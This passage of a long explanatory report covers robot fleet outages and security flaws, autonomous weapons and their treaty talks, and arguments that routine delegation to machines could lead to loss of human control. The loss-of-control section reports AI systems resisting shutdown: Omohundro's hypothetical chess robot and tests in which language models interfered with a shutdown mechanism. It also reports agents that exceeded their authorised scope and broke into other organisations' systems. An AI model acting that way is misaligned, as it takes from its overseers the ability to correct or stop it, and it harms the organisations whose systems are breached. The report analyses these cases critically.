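Experts disagree about the lesson. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to be at fault and called the stoppage an "operational management failure". Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, blamed the requirement for a mobile connection and argued that less human involvement would be safer, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. His argument gets some support from Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the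 real world* (2025), which reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But that total may include crossings that a human assistant approved, so it doesn't show how well the cars would have done alone.

Waymo now gets an automatic alert when its cars' requests for help with dark traffic lights suddenly increase. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for help less often. This should help in the next power cut, but every car in the region will rely on the marking, so a mistake in it could affect them all.

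A shared cause can also disable many robots at once. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars stuck in the same holiday traffic jam ran out of battery and blocked the road for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). San Francisco wants regulators to require stricter emergency plans as a company's fleet grows. This makes sense, because a larger fleet can create a larger jam even if each car is equally reliable.

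### A hundred robotaxis in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese internet company Baidu stopped in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system malfunction". According to the Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026), some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. Police reported no injuries, but a later Chinese account, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), describes several rear-end collisions.

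According to the same account, the cars stopped because they lost their connection to Baidu's cloud platform, and their fallback was to stop where they were. This is plausible, since Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reported that a voice message in one car blamed a "network issue". But The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported that neither Baidu nor the government had published details of the cause by late July.

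If the account is right, each car did what its designers intended. Stopping may be a reasonable fallback for one car on a quiet street, where staff can soon collect it, but it works badly when a hundred cars stop on main roads and all their passengers need help at once. One passenger called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). The same article reported that Baidu's service had returned to parts of Wuhan about four months after the stoppage.

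The outage also affected Baidu's competitors. Chinese regulators stopped issuing new robotaxi licences, so other companies couldn't add cars or expand to new cities, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Licensing resumed after an industry-wide review. A draft Chinese standard would require cars to handle the situation with their onboard systems when the connection or remote help fails. That would make a server failure less likely to stop a whole fleet, although the cars would still have the same software bugs.

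### Security

Networked robots often share passwords or digital keys, a channel for software updates, and the AI model that controls them. A weakness in any of these can expose many robots at once. Robots from different makers can also share a weakness. For example, if several makers use the same general AI model to plan their robots' tasks, an error or outage in that model can affect all of their products.

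A random fault causes harm when certain conditions happen to occur, and engineers can try to estimate how often they do. An attacker can instead search for a weakness that many robots share and wait for the worst moment to use it, such as a power cut when the operators are already busy. Past accident rates are therefore of little use for estimating the risk of attack.

In September 2025, researchers disclosed a weakness that could give an attacker full control of robots from Unitree, the maker of the G1 humanoid. It affected several models, including robot dogs and humanoids, because their firmware (the basic software that runs a device) came from the same code, according to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a vulnerability record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. Unitree replied that it had fixed most of the problems and would soon release an update, according to Pandaily. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches,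 founder of the security company Alias Robotics, complained in PC Gamer that Unitree had ignored earlier warnings.

In August 2026 another researcher disclosed further weaknesses in the G1 and showed that one compromised robot could attack another. Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* notes that he tested this on only two robots, so it is unclear how far an attack would spread in a warehouse full of them. Unitree fixed a related flaw in its cloud service within about two months, but The Hacker News could not confirm any firmware release that fixed the robots (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). A maker can repair its own server once for all customers, but a firmware fix has to be installed on every robot.

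Makers can limit the damage by giving each robot its own key, so that a stolen key doesn't give access to the other robots. They can also design robots to accept only updates that carry the maker's digital signature, and include a stop button that works without a network. But if attackers steal the maker's signing key, the robots will accept malicious updates signed with it.

### Correcting every robot at once

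The same update channel lets a maker correct a whole fleet quickly. Three days after the San Francisco power cut, Waymo was sending its cars an update for driving during outages. When one taxi driver learns to handle dark traffic lights better, the others don't improve, and no company could retrain thousands of drivers within days. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, and fast corrections may be one reason.

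An update can reach every car in a fleet and still not fix the fault. In June 2026, a month after pausing its freeway rides, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars because some had failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. It resumed freeway driving in July, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Three of its cars then entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and in November another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic.

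Nobody was hurt in the construction-zone incidents, but California barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other US markets. One order removed a known hazard from every freeway in the state, which is another advantage of central control. Regulators have no comparable way to stop all the human drivers who keep making the same mistake.

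Makers can reduce the risk of a bad update by sending it to a few robots first. Suppose a faulty update gives each robot a 1% chance of failing each day. If the maker tries it on 10 of its 1,000 robots for ten days, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure before the other 990 get the update. But if the update corrects a dangerous fault, those 990 robots keep the fault for ten more days.

A small trial in normal conditions can't reveal a fault that only appears in a power cut, or the queue that forms when hundreds of self-driving cars need help at once. To find these problems, companies have to rehearse emergencies, for instance by disconnecting many test cars together or sending their remote assistants a surge of simulated requests. San Francisco has asked regulators to make companies test their emergency plans with city agencies, on paper and, if the agencies request it, on the road.

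## Weapons that select their own targets

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input. Some autonomous weapons use no AI at all, and many military drones aren't autonomous, because a pilot still chooses the target. A News, a Turkish broadcaster, points out that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Robotaxis and factory arms injure people only by accident, but a weapon is meant to destroy things and kill people, so it can work perfectly and still do terrible harm if it attacks the wrong target.

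### From finding to attacking

In an attack, a person or machine has to find an object, identify it, track it, select it as a target and strike it. Machines have done some of these steps for decades. A heat-seeking missile of the 1950s could track and hit an aircraft, but a pilot had to select the aircraft first. Newer weapons divide the steps differently between people and machines.

| Step | Phalanx ship-defence gun | Harpy loitering munition | Drone with automatic final approach |
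|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Machine | Machine, in an area that a person chose | Person, on video |
| Identifying | Machine, mainly by speed and course | Machine, by radar signal | Person |
| Tracking | Machine | Machine | Machine, once the person has marked the target |
| Selecting | Machine, though a supervisor can abort | Machine | Person |
| Attacking | Machine | Machine | Machine |

A loitering munition is a flying bomb that circles over an area until a target appears. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from around 1990, searches for radar signals and dives into the transmitter. No one approves the particular radar it attacks, so the Harpy fits the definition of an autonomous weapon. Many other loitering munitions send video to an operator, who picks the target.

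With automatic final approach, an operator marks a vehicle on the screen and software steers the drone for the last stretch. A person selects the target, but the software must then keep track of it. If the marked lorry drives behind some trees and a similar one comes out, the drone may hit a lorry that nobody selected.

Outsiders often cannot tell how much of an attack a person decided. The same drone may have a manual and an automatic mode, and neither the wreckage nor a video of the strike shows which was on. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a drone had selected a person by itself or that anyone had died in such an attack, though newspapers described this as the first time an autonomous drone had attacked people. The manufacturer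 says an operator has to confirm each attack.

It remains unclear whether fully autonomous lethal weapons are in use. Experts say there is no evidence of this yet, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, which relays the German news agency DPA. Activists say that drones capable of striking independently have already been used to some extent, according to Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Part of this disagreement is over definitions, since the Harpy has been able to select radars as targets for more than thirty years. Only control logs could settle the rest, and armies don't publish them.

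### Why armies want less human control

Jamming is the most immediate reason to give drones more autonomy. A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link, and an enemy who drowns out the signal can make it miss or crash. Software on the drone can finish the attack without the link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that such software raised the share of Ukrainian drones that reached their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, an army would need one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten. The estimate doesn't cover how often a drone hits the wrong target.

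Autonomy isn't the only way around jamming, however. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable that unrolls behind them. This link can't be jammed, but the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

Missile defence leaves less choice about whether to automate. If a missile appears 20 km from a ship, the crew has 67 seconds to respond if it flies at 300 m/s, and 22 seconds if it flies at 900 m/s. Both figures include the time the ship's own weapon needs to reach the missile. The response has to be automatic, according to Bainbridge's rule for emergencies that unfold within seconds.

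One operator can also launch more weapons than they can supervise. Suppose 50 drones find possible targets within five minutes. If the operator needs 30 seconds to study each video, checking them all would take 25 minutes. To keep up, the operator would have to approve a target every six seconds. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026) reports that operators in Ukraine increasingly give tasks to groups of drones rather than flying each one. Manufacturers there expect reconnaissance drones to fly without an operator, but they expect a person to still decide whether to strike.

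### The Patriot shootings

Nahavandi gives the American Patriot air-defence system as an example of a weapon with a human in the loop, but it also has an automatic firing mode. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. In 2004, the UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported that the Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The criteria were broad enough to fit many such missiles worldwide, and the Tornado's flight path matched them. The aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed. The Patriot battery lacked some of the identification codes, and its crew had no wider picture of the air traffic because their main communications equipment was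 still on the way from the United States.

The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They were fully trained, but the training had concentrated on recognising threats in general rather than on spotting false alarms. They fired, and both men in the Tornado died. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

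A day or so later, the instruments in an American F-16 warned of a hostile radar, and the pilot fired at what turned out to be a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system again mistook an aircraft for a missile.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence department, reviewed the Patriot missile system's performance and reported in 2005 that it operated largely automatically and that operators had been trained to trust its software. That approach makes sense against a barrage of missiles, but the Patriots in Iraq faced only nine enemy missiles, while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. If the software had mistaken one mission in 10,000 for a missile, an error rate that would look excellent in a test, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Nearly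 one alarm in three would then have been a friendly aircraft.

The system that killed the Tornado's crew formally had a human in the loop, but its operators had almost nothing to go on except the classification they were supposed to check. By identifying the target, the software had more or less selected it. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who studied the shootings, blamed "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". It would be unfair to blame only the operators, because the army had taught them to trust the system and had sent one battery to war without its communications equipment.

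### Four arguments against autonomous weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, argues that autonomous weapons can be unpredictable in a way that a bullet is not. An artillery shell usually lands near the point somebody aimed at, whereas an autonomous weapon can attack anything in its search area that resembles its target. Suppose it searches for military lorries in an area with 20 civilian lorries per square kilometre, and mistakes one in 1,000 of them for a target. It would pick out an average of two civilian lorries in a search area of 100 square kilometres, but only 0.02 in one square kilometre. A commander can therefore make the weapon much safer by limiting the area it searches. Limiting the search time also helps, because new vehicles keep arriving.

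Many military vehicles have distinctive shapes, which makes them easy to identify. People are harder to judge, because a farmer may carry a rifle and a wounded soldier may be trying to surrender. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the ICRC, says that these systems don't understand context as people do and that the risk of misidentifying a target is "incredibly high", according to IBTimes UK.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, warns that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction, because a small group could launch as many as it could afford. A massacre with rifles takes many people, some of whom may refuse to take part. Ukraine already makes more than a million small drones a year, so manufacturing is no longer much of an obstacle for a state at war. But nobody has yet carried out the kind of attack Russell describes, and an attacker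 would still need explosives, transport and a way past any defences.

The UN human rights office warns that autonomous weapons that target people will become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them, A News reports. Simple drone attacks don't require a state. The Islamic State group was dropping grenades from shop-bought drones in Iraq a decade ago. Armed groups lacked software that finds a person, but the Drone-Bench results suggest that general AI models can now write it. A treaty would do little to stop that code from spreading. It could make complete weapons harder to buy, which would matter because few armed groups could build an arsenal as reliable as a state's.

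Finally, automated forces might escalate a conflict before anyone could stop them. If each side's weapons respond to the other's within seconds, a false alarm could turn into a battle that neither government wanted. A partial analogy is the stock market fall of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive US share prices down by more than 5% within minutes. The fall in one important futures contract ended after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, but hostile armies have no equivalent system to pause them both. There's little direct evidence that automated forces would behave like automated trading, though. In a wargame that the RAND Corporation reported in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems did lead to unintended escalation, but that result reflects only what a few players did in an invented crisis.

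### Could machines obey the laws of war better than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the 2000s that machines could eventually behave more lawfully in battle than people do. A robot doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself. It feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge, and it could combine information from many sensors faster than a soldier can. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a component that checks each planned attack and blocks any that would break the laws of war. It works much like a robot's safety filter, but enforces legal rules instead of a minimum distance.

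Arkin is right that human conduct in war is a low standard for robots to meet. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or destroying their property unnecessarily.

Fear and expectation also distort what people perceive. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's computer had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, while crew members who expected an attack reported that it was descending towards them. This is probably the best case for Arkin's view. But the computer hadn't identified the aircraft as an airliner either, so an automatic system might have fired too.

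In the Tornado case, by contrast, the software misclassified the aircraft as a missile heading for a radar, and the people accepted the classification. An ethical governor would not have helped, because it would have received the same wrong classification, and such a missile is a lawful target.

The laws of war differ in how easily a machine could follow them. Parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, take feasible precautions, and avoid civilian harm that is disproportionate to the military advantage they expect. Programmers can give a weapon a list of protected buildings that it must not attack. It's much harder to write a rule for how many civilian deaths would be justified by destroying a bridge, since the answer depends on what the bridge will be used for that week. Human commanders disagree about such questions too, but they can explain their reasoning and answer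 for it in court.

No published trial seems to have compared machines and soldiers on these tasks, so Arkin's claim remains a hypothesis about future machines. He presents it as one, and has supported a moratorium until robots can meet the standard. His argument is strongest when the targets are objects such as radars and missiles, far from civilians, and weakest when they are people in a town. Even if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers, Sparrow's problem of whom to blame for the remaining mistakes would still be unsolved.

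### American policy and the dispute with Anthropic

The US defence department sets its rules for these weapons in Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

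The directive also requires realistic testing, which should catch some failures of the kind seen in Iraq. But "appropriate" has no fixed meaning. A commander who sets a search area and a time limit may have exercised appropriate judgment, even without seeing the targets.

In early 2026 the department pressed AI companies to let it use their models for all lawful purposes. It was already using Anthropic's model, Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that such weapons might one day be critical for national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to control them. The department replied that it had no plans for either use and that a supplier could not dictate how the military operates.

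President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation during the case.

Each side had a reasonable point. Elected governments are generally better placed than companies to set rules for weapons, and an army can't easily plan around restrictions that differ between suppliers. But the directive leaves so much open that "all lawful purposes" could include a weapon that selects human targets by itself. Anthropic's doubts about reliability also seem well founded, since a Claude model flew a drone into a wall a few months later.

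### The negotiations in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. Its review conference, held every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November.

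Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. About 100 states supported such rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, and Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency that relays Reuters, reports around 100. According to RBC-Ukraine, China, Iran and Ukraine were among the states that supported a new protocol or were ready to support one. Having a large army or fighting a war therefore doesn't by itself make a government oppose such a protocol.

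The United States argued that existing international law provides a framework, and proposed five years of talks on a non-binding agreement (Moise, 2026, *Armele autonome, în centrul reuniunii ONU la Geneva*, citing Reuters). Russia and Israel also opposed binding rules, and the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) writes that all three countries considered the demands for such rules premature and excessive. Russia held up the conference on its first day by insisting that observers speak only at the end of the session, a position no other state supported.

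Reports conflict on what Britain, France and Germany wanted from talks on autonomous weapons. Moise says they favoured negotiations that left the legal outcome open, while RBC-Ukraine, citing The Guardian, lists them among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), also citing The Guardian, includes France and Germany in a group of 50 states that had called for a strict negotiating mandate in October. They may have wanted talks to begin soon without committing to a treaty in advance.

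In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the text got weaker during the last night. The plan for a protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. the draft still asked states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. Diplomats who spoke to The Guardian accused the Russian delegation of stalling in bad faith but said the Americans were looking for a text everyone could accept.

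Under the final decision, a group of government experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to A News. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. It wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots had asked for a similar protocol within a year.

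The American argument about existing law is partly right. The duty to spare civilians applies to an autonomous weapon as much as to a rifle, and in 2019 the parties agreed that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because machines can't be. But neither rule specifies how large a search area may be, how long a weapon may search for targets, or what an operator must know before approving a strike. Details of this kind were decisive in the Tornado case. RBC-Ukraine reported that in September American and Russian delegates had removed from an earlier draft a requirement that a person verify targets identified by AI before a strike. Such a check can be meaningless, as it nearly was in 2003, but a rule could also require enough time and independent information to make it useful.

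Supporters of a treaty could move the talks to the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. In October, 163 states backed a resolution there calling for negotiations on an instrument. States negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines outside the convention, after talks within it had produced only weaker limits. Neither Russia nor the United States joined that ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise set firm rules for perhaps a hundred countries but none for several of the armies most likely to use such weapons.

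## How routine delegation could lead to loss of control

Armies give weapons more autonomy partly because the slower side may lose. Companies face a milder form of this pressure whenever a machine could do a job faster without waiting for a person. Some researchers think that many such decisions, each sensible at the time, could add up to loss of control, a condition in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace the systems that act for them. The argument doesn't require a sudden breakthrough or a robot uprising. It has five premises:

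1. Once machines are reliable, human approval looks like a cost.
2. Competitors who keep human approval fall behind.
3. The machines' objectives match human intentions imperfectly.
4. Robots remove the dependence on human labour that now lets people refuse.
5. The change becomes hard to reverse.

The conclusion depends on all five premises, so someone can find each one likely and still doubt the conclusion. For example, if each premise had a 70% chance of being true, given that the ones before it were, the chance that all five are true would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The 70% figure is invented for illustration.

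### Human approval as a cost

Suppose a warehouse pays a person $30 an hour to approve a robot's actions, and each approval takes one minute, so it costs $0.50. If the robot gets one action in 100 wrong and each mistake costs $100, checking saves up to $1 per action and is worth the money. If a better robot gets one action in 1,000 wrong, checking saves at most $0.10 per action, and the owner loses money by checking. Checking could be worth paying for again if a mistake could kill someone, but the owner may not bear the full cost of a death.

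In its report on the Drone-Bench tests, Anthropic says that people at first approved nearly every action of AI coding agents, but within months trusted them with long tasks and rarely stepped in. It expects similar pressure to reduce oversight of robots once models can control them reliably. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, Anthropic found that AI agents still spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, so an agent that never had to wait could do up to five times as much in the same time.

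However, people can keep meaningful control without approving each action, for instance by checking samples of a machine's work. Anthropic's figures partly support this. Setting up, directing and supervising AI took 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 and 22% the following spring, so people were doing more supervision. But by August the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees, which probably left less human attention for each hour of machine work.

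This premise rests on observation, though mainly of software, where people can undo many mistakes. Robot owners may keep requiring human approval for longer, because nobody can undo an injury such as a crushed hand. But Uber cut the number of people in each test car from two to one despite the danger to life.

### Falling behind

In *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* (2014), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that military and economic competition drives the development of autonomous systems. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect AI systems to eventually make better and faster business decisions than people, which may make companies with strict human oversight uncompetitive. They add that employing people involves minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, while AI systems carry few equivalent costs.

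For example, suppose two companies run delivery robots that cost $20,000 a year each, and a supervisor costs $60,000 a year. One company has a supervisor for every 10 robots, which adds $6,000 per robot. The other has one for every 40, which adds $1,500. The second company's costs are about 17% lower, and if profit margins are thin, it could drive the first out of business.

In the robotaxi business, though, some companies with poor safety practices fell behind. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, two years after the crash in Tempe. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, the year after one of them dragged a pedestrian. The accidents contributed to both decisions, though so did other things, including the huge cost of development. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly expect that poorly controlled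 AI will make too many errors to be good business.

Regulators can also remove the competitive disadvantage of human oversight by requiring it of everyone. Airlines compete on price, but their large passenger jets all have two pilots because regulations require them. Such rules are much harder to enforce between rival armies, or between countries that want their own robot industries to beat foreign competitors.

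Companies have cut supervision to grow, but the claim that careful companies will lose to less careful ones is mostly extrapolation. Uber and Cruise suffered commercially after highly visible accidents. A company whose managers gradually lose track of what their machines are doing may not suffer in the same way if nothing dramatic happens.

### Objectives that don't quite match

A robot's objective rarely includes everything its makers want, as DeepMind's brick-flipping arm showed. Omohundro was more worried about systems that can also plan ahead. His example was a chess robot that ranks possible futures by how many games it wins. A future in which someone unplugs the robot ranks very low, because the robot plays no more games. If the robot can predict the unplugging and can prevent it, it will tend to do so, even though nobody programmed it to protect itself. By the same reasoning, it will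 tend to acquire resources and copy itself, since both are useful for almost any goal.

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports that several leading language models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism in tests to finish a task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes this behaviour to ambiguous instructions about which goal came first. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed incidents in which software agents exceeded their authorised scope and broke into other organisations' systems.

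The Google DeepMind team's explanation is good evidence against an innate survival drive, but weaker evidence against Omohundro's argument, because his chess robot also protects itself only for the sake of its task. One commenter on the post made a similar point, and doubted that developers could write an instruction against every harmful shortcut a model might find. The DeepMind team itself sees a risk of accidents when instructions leave something unspecified. A hospital robot that works for months will receive many instructions, and some will conflict in ways nobody foresaw.

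But people deal with imperfect objectives all the time. Employers, for example, correct or replace employees whose goals differ from their own. An imperfect objective leads to loss of control only if correction fails, and most robots can do nothing to prevent correction. π0.7, the model that folds laundry, generates short chunks of motion and has no evident way to tell that someone is about to cut the power. A general AI model that writes a robot's program and directs its work could be able to foresee a correction and prevent it.

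Researchers have observed the mismatch many times in robots and software, but it is an extrapolation to say that it will lead machines to resist correction for long periods outside tests.

### Labour that people can refuse

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Workers have received about 60% of American economic output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70% of it. People can influence this system on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting a company, but they also influence it by being necessary. A government funded by income tax has to keep most of its citizens fit for work. If it were funded by taxes on AI profits instead, it would have less reason to care about them.

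People whose work is needed can also refuse to do it. A ruler who wants to break up a protest needs police officers willing to do so, and some may refuse. Lorry drivers can stop a country's food deliveries within days by striking.

Software alone would leave much of this power in place. El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that language models can affect about half of US job tasks, and that adding robots raises the share to 81%. In transport and logistics, the share rises from less than 15% to about 90%. If AI automated only office work, drivers and warehouse workers could still strike effectively, but robots could make their strikes ineffective too.

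Kulveit and colleagues describe two scenarios. In the milder one, people stay well off through shares or state payments but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the harsher one, machines outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford basic necessities.

But people don't need jobs to have power. Pensioners do no paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are careful not to upset them. Countries that rely on oil revenue offer a rough comparison, since their governments depend less on taxing workers. Many of them are autocracies, which fits the argument, but Norway is not. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, so it may matter a lot whether people secure their rights before government revenue stops depending on them.

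### Robots that build robots

Robots could replace human labour quickly only if huge numbers of them were built, perhaps by other robots. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe three stages in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note. First, AI systems direct human workers and make them more productive. Then robots replace the workers in fully autonomous factories. Finally, tiny machines assemble products. They estimate that the first stage could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second stage, robots and their factories could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology. This assumes that AI has already automated all cognitive work.

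If one million robots double every year, the number after t years is:

1 million × 2^t

If the number of robots doubled every year, one million would become just over a billion in ten years. Past growth was far slower. Between 1993 and 2017, yearly installations of industrial robots doubled about every eight years. At that pace, one million robots would become about 2.4 million in ten years.

The faster growth requires enough materials, energy and factories. If each robot weighs 60 kg, the 512 million built in the tenth year would weigh about 31 million tonnes, less than 2% of the world's annual steel production. If each uses 500 watts on average, a billion robots would use 500 gigawatts, roughly a seventh of the world's electricity. Neither amount is impossible, though the electricity would be hard to supply in time.

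Factories may be a bigger problem. If each factory makes a million robots a year, the tenth year requires 512 factories, twice as many as the year before. The supply of motors, gearboxes, magnets and chips must grow as fast. One slow step does not necessarily limit growth. If a mine takes three years to open, robots could start eight new mines for every one they started three years earlier. But they would have to start each mine at least three years before its metal was needed, and the best deposits would run out first.

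Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses a case for doubling times as short as a week, and the limits that natural resources could impose. Such speeds depend on technology that doesn't exist. Yearly doubling is less speculative because it assumes only present physical technology, but nobody has yet built a factory where robots make complete robots from raw materials without people.

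### What robots can do today, and at what price

The best evidence against a fast path to loss of control comes from Anthropic's robot exposure index, published in September 2026 in *What work can robots do?* The paper found that robots can already perform about three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but can compete with people on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks.

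*로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026) describes an index that covers about 900 occupations and 19,000 tasks, weighted by working time and the number of people employed. The index grades each task by how much someone has to adapt the surroundings to the robot. For 26.3% of physical work, no current robot is good enough. Robots can do another 49.8% only in places built for them, such as an assembly line. They can do the remaining 24% or so in an orderly workplace, such as a warehouse, or in an unpredictable one, such as a street. Physical work makes up 46% of all working hours, so this last group accounts for about 11% of all working hours.

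Few employers switch to robots because doing so rarely saves money. A robot that packs goods by hand costs $45,400 a year, compared with $49,000 for a person, according to El Español. For welders, cleaners and dishwashers, automation costs between 3.8 and almost 6 times as much as hiring someone. A robot can make the weld, but as 최 explains, welders also move large parts, climb ladders and inspect the result, and automating all of that makes the job about five times as expensive. Even if robots became 20% cheaper, they would be competitive for only about 0.8% of working time.

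Anthropic calculates that if robot prices keep falling by about 3% a year, as they have in the past, the competitive share will take 40 years to reach 10%. By then, a robot would cost about 30% of what it does now (0.97^40). If prices fell by 10% a year, they would reach that level in less than 12 years. The 40-year figure is therefore also an extrapolation, and it leaves out the effect Davidson and Hadshar predict, that robots will make robots cheaper. Until someone shows that this can happen, the historical rate is the better guide.

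Robots' abilities are also improving slowly. Each year, robots have become able to do about 2% of the physical work that they previously couldn't. At that rate, they would still be unable to do half of the remaining tasks in 34 years. The past could be a poor guide, since general AI models learned to place a block in a bowl reliably within a few months of 2026, although that is far easier than repairing a boiler.

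Rodney Brooks, who built the reflexive robots of the 1980s, is particularly sceptical about robot hands. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that developers are teaching humanoids with videos and motion data that leave out touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and a person with numb fingertips takes several times as long to light a match. Brooks has a commercial interest in the question because he co-founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, but his argument doesn't depend on it. π0.7's success with laundry in 2026 shows that robots can do some delicate jobs using cameras and joint positions, but not that they can find a screw by feel behind a panel.

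Narayanan and Kapoor give a broader reason to expect slow change. A new technology has to become a useful product, and then companies have to reorganise their work around it. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors because they first had to change their layout and train their workers. Safety rules slow adoption further when a mistake could hurt someone. Consistent with this, Epoch AI finds that companies have put robot navigation into commercial use, for example to deliver food in several cities, but not most industrial and household tasks.

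Slow adoption gives people more time to react, but it doesn't refute the argument, because Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual process. The first workers to lose bargaining power may also be those who have the least. According to El Español, workers in jobs highly exposed to robots earn $22.88 an hour, compared with $52.97 for those in unexposed jobs, and their unemployment rate is more than twice as high. Anthropic found that over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell more in jobs that were more exposed to robots. This loss has been observed for some workers, but the claim that nearly all people will lose the power to refuse is an extrapolation, and at today's robot prices that outcome is distant.

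### Why it could be hard to go back

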